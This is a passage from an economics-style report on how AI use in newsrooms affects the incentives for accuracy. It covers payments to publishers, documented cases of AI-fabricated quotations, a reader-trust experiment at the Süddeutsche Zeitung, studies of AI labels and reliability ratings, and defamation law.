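They tested the rules on answers to 1,974 search queries about the war between the US and Iran in 2026. On average, about 22 publishers had carried each fact or comment that the answers used. Established outlets with large newsrooms would receive 42% of the money if publishers shared it equally and 46–50% if all of it went to the first publisher. Paying the first publisher would restore some of the reward for original reporting that fast copying takes away. But it would also increase the value of a scoop, and in Pant and Trombetta's model, a more valuable scoop leads outlets to publish before they have finished their research.

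None of these payments depends on whether the information is true. Suppose an AI answer uses two claims worth $1 each. Twenty outlets reported the first, a council vote, and one outlet published the second, which is false.

| | First outlet to report the vote | Each of the other 19 | Outlet with the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | $0.05 | $0.05 | $1.00 |
| First publisher takes all | $1.00 | $0.00 | $1.00 |

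Equal sharing pays the outlet with the false claim 20 times as much as an outlet that accurately reported the vote, because no other outlet has that claim. This happens only if the AI system uses the claim, and Mobius and colleagues point out that fabricated stories make up a tiny part of the news people read. The risk is greater for errors in otherwise accurate articles, such as an invented quotation, which an AI system could easily mistake for an exclusive.

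Mobius and colleagues note that paying for verified truth would require a separate source of verification. A marketplace could pay only for claims that a second outlet has independently confirmed, but this would delay payment for true exclusives, which are often the most expensive stories to report. It could also take back payment when an outlet corrects an error, but then outlets would have a reason not to publish corrections.

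## Whether readers punish errors and reward trusted outlets

The payments that AI companies offer outlets don't depend on whether a report is true, so any reward for accuracy must still come mainly from readers. In the checking rule, L is the income an outlet loses when an error comes to light. The examples so far have assumed it is $2,000. Documented AI errors give some idea of the actual loss. A field experiment at a German newspaper measured how much a trusted outlet gains when readers start to worry about fakes.

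### Five errors that came to light

The British trade publication Press Gazette keeps a running list of AI failures in newsrooms, *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026). The oldest case is CNET, an American technology news site. In November 2022 its personal finance team began testing an in-house AI tool that drafted short explainers from editors' outlines. Editors then expanded and corrected the drafts before publication. By January 2023 critics had pointed out factual errors in one explainer. CNET then audited all 77 and corrected 41. Its editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, wrote that a small number needed substantial correction and that several others had lesser faults, such as transposed numbers. Editors had missed these mistakes even though they knew a machine had written the drafts. CNET paused the tool and made its disclosure of AI use more prominent.

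In the second case, the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a summer supplement on Sunday 18 May 2025 that Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had used AI to research. He produced it for King Features, a Hearst-owned company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. Four days later, Fortune (2025) reported that more than half of the books on its reading list did not exist and that Buscaglia admitted he hadn't double-checked what the AI gave him. By then King Features had fired him. The Sun-Times said it had inserted the supplement without editorial review. It removed the section from its electronic edition, promised to hold bought-in content to its own standards, and did not charge subscribers for that edition, according to PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert*.

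In February 2026 Benj Edwards, who covered AI for the technology site Ars Technica, was adding material from a blog post by the software engineer Scott Shambaugh to a draft. He tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract exact quotations, but it refused to process the post. Edwards thought this was because the post described harassment, while Techdirt attributes it to Shambaugh's block on AI crawlers. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with paraphrases that he took for Shambaugh's words. He was ill and in a hurry, and didn't compare them with the original, although he had the post in front of him and the check would have taken a few minutes. In a statement reproduced by Aftermath, he wrote that he asked his boss to pull the article when he realised what had happened. Ars Technica apologised, reviewed other recent work without finding further problems, and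 fired him. Its reporters may no longer use AI to extract or summarise material that they attribute to a named source.

The New York Times took longer to correct a similar mistake. In April 2026 it quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as calling politicians who switch parties "turncoats", a word he had not used. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter hadn't checked it. The newspaper corrected the article on 1 May, more than two weeks after publication. It had attributed the remark to a speech in March, so many people could have known that it was wrong. The Times did not explain in its editors' note how it had learned of the mistake.

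McClatchy, which owns the Sacramento Bee, has an AI tool that produces new articles from ones its reporters have already written. In a 2026 article the tool produced for the Bee about sexual assault allegations against the politician Eric Swalwell, one sentence conflated the experiences of different accusers. The reporters who had worked on the original piece read the new version before publication, as McClatchy requires, but missed the error. When someone noticed it, the newspaper removed the sentence but published no correction, which CJR calls an apparent breach of company policy. In Norway, checking was easy because the person checking had done the reporting. That was also true at the Bee, so knowing the story doesn't guarantee a good check.

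### Who bore the cost

Tobitt's list includes no measured fall in readers, subscriptions or advertising for any of these outlets. The penalties it records fell mostly on individuals and contractors. King Features dropped its freelancer, and Ars Technica dropped its reporter. In March 2026 the New York Times stopped working with a freelance reviewer after a reader noticed that a book review from January resembled one in the Guardian. An AI tool had copied from the Guardian review. The Danish newspaper Berlingske suspended a journalist in May 2026 and removed seven paragraphs because AI had invented or distorted quotations. The publisher of Sports Illustrated ended a contract with a supplier of product reviews in 2023, after Futurism reported that some of the reviewers didn't exist.

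Few of the costs to the outlets themselves have a known monetary value. *Science* magazine is trying to recover a £1,000 fee from someone who posed as a real freelance journalist and apparently used AI to write an article. The Sun-Times's free edition probably cost the paper far more. For example, a newspaper that waived a $3 charge for 20,000 subscribers would give up $60,000, thirty times the assumed L.

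An outlet that dismisses the person responsible for an error protects some of its reputation, so the journalist may have more to lose than the outlet does. Suppose a freelancer earns $20,000 a year from one client and would lose all of it after an exposed error. If 5% of drafts contain errors and one in five errors is exposed, skipping a check costs the freelancer an average of $200 per draft, which is more than enough to justify half an hour of checking.

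The journalists in these cases had that much to lose and still didn't check. They may have thought errors were rarer than they are. Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, used AI summaries of reports to write a blog about journalism, and said afterwards that he had trusted them to be accurate. The freelance journalist Menno van den Bos found quotations that he couldn't verify in 15 of the blog's 53 posts. Vandermeersch had noticed the problem in two posts months earlier and left them uncorrected. Mediahuis suspended him from a fellowship. If the freelancer in the example believes that only one draft in 200 contains an error, the expected loss falls from $200 to $20 and a $30 check no longer seems worth it. If journalists underestimate errors in this way, a realistic idea of how often AI tools invent things would do more good than heavier penalties.

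CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), by one of the people Vandermeersch misquoted, objects that blaming a chatbot provides little accountability. But the exposure is mildly encouraging, because NRC, the newspaper that caught Vandermeersch, belongs to Mediahuis, and in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, outlets with the same owner have reason to protect one another if readers judge them as a group. NRC may have published the story anyway because readers didn't associate it with a former executive's personal blog, or because its editors cared more about the story.

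### Errors that nobody reports

A list of scandals omits every error that nobody noticed, and there could be many of these. If the 41% error rate in Russell and colleagues' sample held for every article that their detector labelled AI-generated, then in four months the newspapers they studied published about 4,000 articles with a false or invented claim. Tobitt's worldwide list has about 30 entries since 2023, and several involve no false statement. Many of the 4,000 articles would have contained only minor errors, and local readers may have spotted some that never became news, but very few can have embarrassed an outlet enough to put it on such a list.

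Some fabrications were discovered only by accident. The Mississippi Free Press published a column by a fake author in April 2026 and became suspicious when the name on the invoice didn't match. An odd payment request had exposed a fake freelancer at Wired the year before. *Science* discovered an impostor three months after publication, when it saw online warnings from Caroline Williams, the journalist being impersonated. OpenAI found almost 100 articles that an Iranian operation had placed in about a dozen outlets under invented names. It found them by investigating accounts on its own service, not through reader complaints. For a well-written fabrication, feedback (q) may be close to zero, and then even a very large L gives an outlet little reason to check.

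Outlets that correct errors openly are also easier to criticise. Bloomberg began adding AI-written summaries to its articles in January 2025. By 29 March, The Washington Times (2025) needed only a Google search to find at least 20 articles from which Bloomberg had removed the summary after publication. The same search wouldn't find a sentence that an outlet had deleted without a notice, as the Sacramento Bee did. If readers judge outlets by their corrections, they may trust an outlet that deletes errors silently more than one that discloses them.

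### The experiment at the Süddeutsche Zeitung

The Munich-based Süddeutsche Zeitung is Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, with about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024. Campante and colleagues worked with it to study how readers respond when they learn how hard it is to recognise AI fakes. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email and 1% of website visitors by pop-up to take a quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 16,195 were subscribers.

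The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two quizzes. The AI quiz showed three pairs of news pictures and asked which image in each pair was AI-generated: the left, the right, both or neither. The control group saw similar pairs of real pictures and had to name the countries where they were taken. Participants answered correctly 28% of the time in the AI quiz, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 88% of the time in the control quiz.

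The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 6, or 0.3 standard deviations, compared with the control group. Concern was already very high, at around 5.6, so it had little room to rise. Trust fell for every source the researchers asked about, including the newspaper that ran the quiz.

| Source | Average trust (0 to 3) | Fall caused by the AI quiz | Fall as a share of the average |
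|---|---|---|---|
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | 2.90 | 0.019 | 0.7% |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.79 | 0.023 | 0.8% |
| Bild (tabloid) | 0.79 | 0.049 | 6% |
| Instagram | 0.74 | 0.047 | 6% |
| TikTok | 0.25 | 0.020 | 8% |
| X | 0.24 | 0.031 | 13% |

All these falls are statistically significant but small. A newspaper that tracked only its trust scores would have concluded that the quiz did slight harm.

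Participants' later behaviour was more favourable to the newspaper. The researchers could follow the browsing of about 6,000 participants, who visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than the control group in the three days after the AI quiz. The effect shrank over the following weeks, and after the first five days it was too small to distinguish from chance. Heavy readers increased their visits, while light readers didn't change theirs. Participants read more articles about politics and economics, but not about sport or AI.

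The effect on subscriptions appeared more slowly. After two months the difference was too small to be sure of, but after five months retention was 1.1 percentage points higher among people who had taken the AI quiz. Only about 3.5% of subscribers had cancelled by then, so the quiz reduced cancellations by roughly a third. Campante and colleagues put the additional subscription income at €456,000 a year. That figure makes sense if the effect applied to all 285,000 of the newspaper's online subscribers, since 1.1% of them is about 3,100 people, each worth about €145 a year.

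This is a large return on a four-minute quiz, but the estimate is uncertain. It comes from 6,158 subscribers, about half of whom took the AI quiz, so the difference amounts to around 35 people. By the usual statistical standard, the true effect could be between 0.3 and 2.1 percentage points, or very roughly €100,000 to €800,000 a year.

### How a less trusted newspaper can gain readers

Campante and colleagues use a model to explain why people would read a newspaper more after coming to trust it less. In the model, readers want accurate information and use an outlet less the noisier its reports are, meaning the further they tend to be from the truth. AI fakes add Δ (delta) to the noise of ordinary outlets. A trustworthy outlet keeps some of the fakes out, so its noise rises by only αΔ, where α (alpha) is between 0 and 1.

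Suppose a newspaper has a noise of 1 and its rival a noise of 2. Readers have a fixed amount of time for news and divide it in inverse proportion to noise, so the newspaper gets two thirds of it. Fakes then add 2 to the rival's noise.

| | Newspaper's noise | Rival's noise | Newspaper's share of reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fakes | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| A quarter of the fakes get past the newspaper (α = 0.25) | 1.5 | 4 | 73% |
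| Half get past it (α = 0.5) | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| Three quarters get past it (α = 0.75) | 2.5 | 4 | 62% |

The newspaper becomes less reliable in all three cases, and readers are right to trust it less. It still gains readers if its noise grows by a smaller proportion than its rival's. Here, that requires keeping out more than half of the fakes. A mid-market outlet that does some checking, but not enough, would lose readers.

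The trust scores partly fit this account. Trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by less than 1% of its starting level, compared with 6% to 13% for the tabloid and the social media platforms. But among the participants whose browsing the researchers could follow, trust in the newspaper fell by just as much, while trust in X and TikTok hardly changed. It is therefore not clear that the people whose visits increased had lost more trust in the alternatives.

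In an extension of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on keeping fakes out. Better outlets spend more, and a rise in misinformation generally leads to more spending on trustworthiness, which would help accuracy. The opposite happens in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, which leaves out reputation. The result also gives newsrooms a reason to be careful with their own AI tools. A newspaper that published unchecked AI drafts would add its own falsehoods. If that moved α from 0.25 to 0.75, its share of reading time would be 62% instead of 73%.

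### How far the result applies

Campante told Nieman Lab, in an interview excerpted in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, that when he planned the experiment he had wondered whether seeing how hard fakes are to spot would make people more willing to pay for news they trust. The amount that participants said they would pay was the same in both groups, although the model's extensions imply that trustworthy outlets could charge more. The newspaper's gain came from people who stayed at the existing price.

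The worry also seems to have faded. In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no difference between the two groups in concern about misinformation or in trust. This makes the subscription result harder to explain. Perhaps a few readers who had been thinking of cancelling changed their minds in the first weeks and then kept paying out of habit. If so, the newspaper would need to repeat the reminder regularly to keep the benefit.

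One of the researchers, Felix Hagemeister, is a data scientist at the newspaper. But *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), the study's registration, listed trust, subscriptions and later browsing as the main outcomes before the experiment began, so the team did not pick the favourable measures afterwards. The choice of participants is a bigger limitation. Nearly all of them already subscribed to the newspaper and gave it almost the highest possible score for trust, and about half were 60 or older. Someone who gets their news from social media and has no trusted newspaper to return to might respond to the same quiz by giving up on news.

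The quiz was also about other people's fakes, not the newspaper's own use of AI, to which readers might react quite differently. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. The choice of image hardly affected average demand for the outlet's newsletter. But people who believed the image came from AI were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even if they had seen the real photograph. Many people believed the real photograph was AI-generated.

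The experiment didn't randomly assign these beliefs, and people who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect it of using AI. If the belief does reduce demand, though, readers are punishing suspected AI use whether or not they are right. The penalty may be large, but it is only loosely connected to accuracy, because a careful outlet with real photographs loses some readers to false suspicion while a careless one avoids the penalty if its images look convincing.

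A later trial at the Süddeutsche Zeitung should give a more precise answer about other people's fakes. Campante and colleagues (2025), in *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, first planned for about 100,000 subscribers and then raised the number to 150,000, split into three equal groups. One group received an article with a quiz on recognising deepfake videos, another received a link to an ordinary article, and the third received no email. The third group is useful because any email from a newspaper might remind people that they subscribe. The trial ended on 1 October 2025. Its registry entry lists no results, and the team's presentation in July 2026 covered only the earlier experiment.

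### How large L is likely to be

If a subscriber is worth €145 a year, and a euro is treated as a dollar for simplicity, an L of $2,000 is equivalent to 14 people canceling for a year because of an error. Fourteen cancellations would be one in 20,000 of the Süddeutsche Zeitung's subscribers. If 5% of drafts contain errors and each error has a one-in-five chance of being exposed, a $30 check of each draft pays for itself once L reaches $3,000, or about 21 cancellations.

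Nobody could detect a loss of that size in ordinary subscription data. The margin of error in the 2025 experiment, scaled up to the whole subscriber base, was about 2,600 people. The lack of measured losses in the newsroom cases is therefore weak evidence that L is small. Checking every article could make good financial sense for a large subscription newspaper even if its accounts could never prove it.

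Small newspapers have less revenue at risk from an exposed error. If it drives away the same one subscriber in 20,000, a local paper with 3,000 subscribers loses on average about a seventh of a subscriber, worth some $22. Even if 41% of its AI drafts contained errors and readers found out about all of them, the expected loss would be only $9 per article, far below the $30 cost of a check. This may partly explain why Russell and colleagues found so much more AI text at smaller papers. Local readers might react more strongly, since they often know the people and places in the story. At a 41% error rate, about one subscriber in 6,000 would have to leave after each exposed error to justify the check.

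Lost subscribers are only part of L. After one faulty explainer, CNET reviewed all 77, which at $30 each would cost $2,310. That is slightly more than the assumed L, even if no readers left. The cost of an audit grows with the number of unchecked articles an outlet has published. An outlet with 2,600 of them would pay $78,000 for the same audit, although it could decide not to do one.

For outlets that depend on advertising, the heaviest loss may come from a platform instead of from readers. Tobitt reports that Google had apparently begun to suppress Brown Brothers Media's websites in search before the company stopped publishing in 2026. If Google had done so when the false articles first appeared, the company would have had much less to gain from them.

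## Labels and reliability ratings

An exposed error does an outlet little harm, partly because readers seldom know how the outlet produced an article or how carefully anyone checked it. Outlets could disclose their use of AI, or a third party could rate each outlet's reliability.

### Why silence should look bad

Economists have an old argument that honest sellers will reveal their quality without any law. A column on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise research, cites 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Suppose five newspapers check 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their articles and can prove it at no cost. If all of them stay silent, readers assume the average, 60%, so the best two gain by publishing their figures. Readers then assume the average of the other three, 40%, so the newspaper that checks 60% publishes too. The average of the last two is 30%, so the newspaper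 that checks 40% also publishes. Only the worst stays silent, and readers can infer that it checks 20%.

Economists call this process unravelling, and it often fails to happen. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, review the reasons, one of which is that buyers may not draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which one player knew something and chose whether to reveal it to another. Players revealed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback. If newspaper readers kept assuming 60% for any silent newspaper, the two worst would never publish their figures.

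### Why the argument fails for AI use

An AI label describes how an outlet produced an article, but readers have to guess what that implies about accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of articles are AI drafts, and that 41% of AI drafts and 5% of human ones contain an error. Without labels, readers who know only these averages would put the chance of an error in any article at about 7%. If an outlet checks its AI drafts so well that only 5% contain errors, and then labels them, the same readers will put the chance at 41%. The outlet could add that an editor checked the draft, but a careless outlet could make the same claim.

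Newsrooms can also safely leave AI use undisclosed, because readers can't reliably recognise AI text. If a label reduced an article's income by $2 and exposure of hidden AI use cost $500, a newsroom would earn more by not labelling unless readers found out about more than one in 250 of its unlabelled AI articles. Russell and colleagues found that newspapers hardly ever disclose AI use, so they behave as if the risk were low.

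Outlets that don't use AI are the ones with something favourable to reveal, and some have begun to advertise it. *Every new AI launch is making the backlash worse* (Pachal, 2026) lists the American radio company iHeartMedia, which promises its programmes are "Guaranteed Human", and The Tyee, a Canadian news site with a no-AI policy for its journalism. Pachal considers this a stronger signal than any survey, because the companies are betting on it. But readers can't verify the promise either, and an outlet could truthfully make it without ever checking its human-written articles.

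### What labels do to trust

Toff and Simon tested labels on real AI-written news in *Or they could just not use it?*. Each of 1,483 Americans read one of three stories written by software from HeyWire AI, a Californian start-up. The stories covered the film "Barbie", a summit of the BRICS countries and the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. The researchers randomly decided whether a reader saw a label disclosing the use of AI and, separately, whether the story ended with links to the articles the software had drawn on. Every story carried the byline of an invented outlet, "Intelligent Press".

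Readers who saw no label rated the outlet's trustworthiness 5.9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and readers who saw the label rated it 5.5, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Both groups rated the article itself equally accurate and fair, so the label reduced trust in the outlet but not in the report. This drop appeared mainly when the story had no list of sources. A list of sources may preserve trust better than a promise of human review because readers can follow the links.

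Readers who already trusted the news, and those who knew most about how journalists work, reacted most strongly to the label. These readers seem more likely than others to pay for a newspaper, so a subscription outlet's loss could be larger than the average. Yet more than 80% of participants, whether or not they saw the label, said outlets should tell readers when they use AI. An established newspaper might lose less trust than an invented one like "Intelligent Press", whose name may have made some readers think of AI even without the label.

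Other experiments also found small penalties. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label lowered the perceived accuracy of AI-generated headlines by 0.12 points on a six-point scale. The effect was similar for true headlines and for ones that people had written, because readers took the label to mean that no human had been involved. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a note that ChatGPT had generated an article on universal basic income reduced readers' confidence in the article's accuracy but otherwise had limited effects. Averages can hide strong reactions, though. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, which covers newsrooms' tests on their own stories, warns that a significant part of the audience intensely distrusts any use of AI.

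### Whether labels cost money

A more detailed label could correct the belief that no human was involved. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, compared articles with no label, a one-line label, or a paragraph-long label. The longest label described what the AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the text, and gave an address for reporting errors. ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written each article. After each article, readers could spend a token to see which news story it came from, and after each set of four they decided whether they would subscribe to the invented outlet.

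| | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the article (3 to 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source readers looked up | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Decisions to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The reassuring paragraph-long label did more damage than the one-line label, although about two thirds of participants said they preferred it. The study had only 34 participants, mostly recruited around a research campus, and the 28% represents 10 of 36 decisions. Everyone also read the unlabelled articles first, so some of the drop could reflect tiredness or familiarity. Nobody paid for a subscription. Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, concludes that neither label builds trust the way journalists hope. Many participants suggested a short label with the details one click away.

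The increase in source-checking might help accuracy, because readers who look at sources are more likely to find errors, which raises feedback (q). But participants mostly said they had looked up a source because the topic interested them, and they saw only its headline and the publisher's logo.

Evidence on what people do with labelled work is scarce and less discouraging. In *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024), Swiss readers became more willing to continue an article after learning that AI had helped to write it, apparently out of curiosity, but no more willing to read such news in future. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson asked 654 people to rate a short story labelled as human or AI work and, with real incentives, to say what they would pay to finish it. People rated the story lower when it had the AI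 label, but offered as much money and spent as long reading it. The study used fiction, where mistakes matter less than in news.

Outlets that automate everything may lose more. *AI in the Newsroom* (Nanz, Binder and Matthes, 2025) described an invented news site to 1,261 Germans, who trusted it less if its news was produced by AI rather than trained journalists, particularly on politics. Prajod and colleagues report that they were also less willing to accept advertising there. A registered trial, also titled *AI in the Newsroom*, runs until August 2027 and should provide better evidence. It randomly assigns readers of a regional newspaper to articles by journalists, language models or both together, and measures clicks and what readers do afterwards.

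### Ratings of whole outlets

An outside rater has no reason to hide an outlet's faults, though it may have its own biases or customers. NewsGuard, which also counts AI content farms, scores outlets from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including whether they pass fact-checks, cite sources properly, separate news from opinion and disclose their ownership. In search results and social media feeds, its browser extension puts a green shield beside links to sites it rates reliable and a red one beside links to sites it rates unreliable.

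Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, paid a random part of a large American panel to install the extension in mid-2020. They recorded the browsing of 968 people and surveyed 3,337. After about three weeks, the news read by people with the extension was no more reliable than the news read by the others, and both groups were equally likely to believe popular false claims about the coronavirus and the Black Lives Matter movement. The study was large enough to detect fairly small effects.

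Most participants had little room to improve. Their news initially scored 87.6 on average, and more than 65% had visited no unreliable site in the preceding weeks. Among the tenth with the least reliable news, the average score rose by 5.4%, and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the free version of the extension stopped working. Aslett and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so it is only tentative evidence that the shields help the people who need them most.

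Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, found a way to make the same ratings effective. Their experiment with more than 3,000 American Facebook users first showed that participants judged reliability poorly. The correlation between their perceptions of the reliability of the news pages they followed and NewsGuard's ratings was only 0.19, while the corresponding correlation for political slant was 0.61. Participants also wanted pages that scored about 15 points higher than the ones they followed, roughly the difference between The Huffington Post and The New York Times.

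The researchers gave some participants reliability ratings, some a list of news pages that they could follow or unfollow with one click, and some both.

| What participants received | Pages added, on average | Reliability of the pages they followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 0.09 | No detectable change |
| One-click list only | 1.90 | Small change, not statistically significant |
| Ratings and one-click list | 2.00 | Up by 0.21 standard deviations |

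The improvement lasted at least until the final survey, four weeks later. It was similar among people who believed the researchers could no longer see which pages they followed, so a wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain it. Ratings seem to change behaviour when people see them while choosing their sources, but people rarely make that choice. About 70% of participants couldn't recall the last news page they had followed.

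Ratings reward an outlet only if they bring it income. Following a page raised the chance that a participant would visit the outlet's website in the next month by about 10.6 percentage points. At that rate, an outlet that gained 10,000 followers would gain about 1,060 visitors. If each came once and a visit were worth 2.5 cents, as at the local newspaper in the earlier example, the outlet would earn about $26, less than the $30 cost of one check. The true figure is higher because the researchers recorded visits on computers but not phones. Even so, a rating would probably have to reach millions of people as they chose which outlets to follow before it paid for much fact-checking.

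A single score also covers everything an outlet publishes, so a newspaper with careful political reporting and unchecked AI-written health pages gets the same score for both.

### What labels do to unlabelled items

Warnings on individual stories are more precise, but they also affect the stories without warnings. Capozza and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand, in which labels on some false headlines made people rate the unlabelled ones as more accurate.

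Readers can be right to trust unlabelled headlines more when fact-checkers label some of the false ones. If 20 of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers label 10 of them, the chance that an unlabelled headline is false falls from 20% to about 11%. But readers who overestimate how many false headlines the fact-checkers catch will trust the unlabelled ones too much. A reader who thinks they catch 18 of the 20 will put the chance that an unlabelled headline is false at about 2%. False headlines that escape labelling are then more likely to be believed than they would be with no labels at all.

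AI labels carry the same risk, and it is greater because outlets use so few of them. At the rates that Russell and colleagues found, learning that an article has no AI label should lower a reader's estimate of the chance that AI helped write it only from 9.1% to about 8.8%, so a missing label is very weak evidence of human work.

Labels also tend to arrive late. Capozza and colleagues report that Community Notes, corrections that X users attach to posts, cut the spread of those posts by about 61% but reduced total engagement by no more than about 15%, because most people had already seen the posts. Labels for falsehood also don't apply to slant. In a study by Allen, Watts and Rand, vaccine-sceptical posts without a misinformation flag had an estimated 46 times the effect of flagged posts on people's vaccination plans, because far more people saw them.

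### Scoring articles by machine

AI could remove the limits on coverage and speed. Experts rate a sample of articles for reliability, and a model learns to predict their ratings and then scores new articles as outlets publish them. If a score cost one cent, scoring all 186,507 articles that Russell and colleagues collected would cost less than $1,900, compared with about $5.6 million for human checks at $30 each.

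Scores like these would probably be more informative about outlets than about single articles. For example, a model might flag 60% of articles that contain an error and 10% of those that don't.

| | Careful outlet | Careless outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with an error | 5% | 41% |
| Articles the model flags | 12.5% | 30.5% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 24% | 81% |

Three quarters of the warnings about the careful outlet would be mistaken, so showing them to readers would be unfair. But if the model scored 200 articles from each outlet, it would flag about 25 from the careful one and 61 from the careless one, a difference too large to be chance. Frequent scoring could also quickly reveal that a new owner had stopped checking articles, as Brown Brothers Media did at the titles it bought.

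Using more articles does not correct a bias in the ratings that the model learned from. Capozza and colleagues warn that such scores automate the raters' judgement. If the experts had distrusted the plain style of small local newspapers, the model might flag 25% of those newspapers' sound articles instead of 10%. A careful local newspaper would then have 27% of its articles flagged, almost the same share as the careless outlet. Experts who shared the public's expectations might also mark down true but surprising reports, which would give outlets another reason to withhold them.

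A model that rates an article's reliability from its text alone can't confirm quotations with the people quoted. It relies on signs of careful work, such as named sources and cautious wording, and an outlet could have a language model rewrite a draft until it showed enough of them. A model that compared articles with public documents would be harder to game.

Capozza and colleagues write that generative AI makes it cheaper to judge the content people read, while earlier digital tools made it cheaper to measure readers' behavior. A social media platform could rank news by quality instead of engagement, but might lose money by doing so. In an experiment that Capozza and colleagues cite, hiding toxic posts reduced engagement.

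Newspapers can put such a model to more immediate use by scoring their own drafts before publication. If the careful outlet's editors checked only the flagged drafts and caught every error in them, they would check one draft in eight and lower the error rate from 5% to 2%. At $30 per check, that would cost an average of about $4 per article. If readers learn of one error in five and an exposed error costs $2,000, it would save $12 per article. Checking every article would cost $30 each and save only $20.

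## Liability, labelling laws and press codes

An outlet that cares only about income compares the cost of a check with the income it expects to lose by publishing an error. Laws and press codes can change both amounts. Defamation law adds damages and lawyers' fees to the loss. A labelling law requires the outlet to tell readers how it produced an article, and adds a fine for hiding it. A press code gives anyone who spots an error a place to complain. Public funding can lower what the outlet pays for reporting and checking.

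### Suing over a false report

Defamation law lets people sue a publisher over a false statement that damages their reputation. Suppose one error in 100 defames somebody, one in ten of those people sues, and each lawsuit costs the outlet $300,000. The expected legal cost is then $300 per error. If 5% of drafts contain errors, that adds $15 per draft to the $20 expected loss from readers in the earlier example, so a $30 check becomes worth paying for.

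Liability discourages errors even when readers cannot find out the truth, because a person falsely accused of theft knows the report is wrong and has a reason to prove it. Some articles carry much more legal risk than others. If one in ten errors in crime reports defames someone, the legal risk is $150 per draft, while a weather report carries almost none. Russell and colleagues found that newspapers use AI far more for weather than for crime, which is consistent with this difference in risk, although weather data are also easier to automate.

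In the United States, defamation claimants must show that the publisher was at fault, and the standard depends on who they are. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true, and the Supreme Court later applied the same standard to other public figures. Recklessness here means publishing despite serious doubts, so an editor who never looked closely at an AI draft might escape liability because they had no doubts about it. But courts count deliberately avoiding the truth as recklessness, and a claimant could also argue that an editor who knew how often a tool invents quotations must have had doubts.

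Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. If a newsroom requires a person to check every AI draft and nobody checked the one in question, that rule could become evidence against it.

Defamation law in England and Wales is harder on publishers. Claimants must show serious harm to their reputation, but they don't have to prove that the publisher was careless or that the statement was false. The publisher has to prove that it was true or rely on another defence. One defence protects publishers who reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest, and courts consider what they did to verify the story. An outlet that published an AI draft without reading it would struggle to use that defence.

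The best-known decided case about AI text concerns a chatbot rather than a newspaper. In 2023 ChatGPT told Fred Riehl, who edited a website about guns, that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. He sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, in Georgia and lost in May 2025. The judge found that Riehl had not believed the claim and that OpenAI's warnings about errors would have stopped a reasonable reader from taking it as fact. Riehl had checked the claim and never published it. If he had published it, his readers would have seen an ordinary news report with no warning, and his site would have been much easier to sue.

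Defamation law does not cover most errors, because they mislead readers without harming any particular person's reputation. Examples include the invented books in the Chicago Sun-Times's summer supplement, the transposed numbers at CNET and bad diet advice in a health article. Defamation law also does nothing about a story that no outlet reported, and little about slant.

Other laws cover some of the gaps. The Daily Mail misleadingly placed a picture of the British businessman Dale Vince beside a headline about a "sex pest" donor, and in July 2026 he won damages on appeal under data protection law (Tobitt, 2026, *Dale Vince wins damages on appeal over 'unfair' Daily Mail headline juxtaposition*). Outlets that let software choose headlines and pictures run a similar risk, even when every sentence of the article is true.

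### Complaining to a press regulator

Many British newspapers belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), a regulator that its member publishers fund. It handles complaints under the Editors' Code, which requires members to take care not to publish inaccurate or misleading information and to correct significant errors promptly. The code applies to what an outlet publishes, so an invented quotation can breach it whether a reporter or a language model made it up. Complaining is free, and readers can report a significant inaccuracy even if it isn't about them, so the code covers many errors that defamation law does not.

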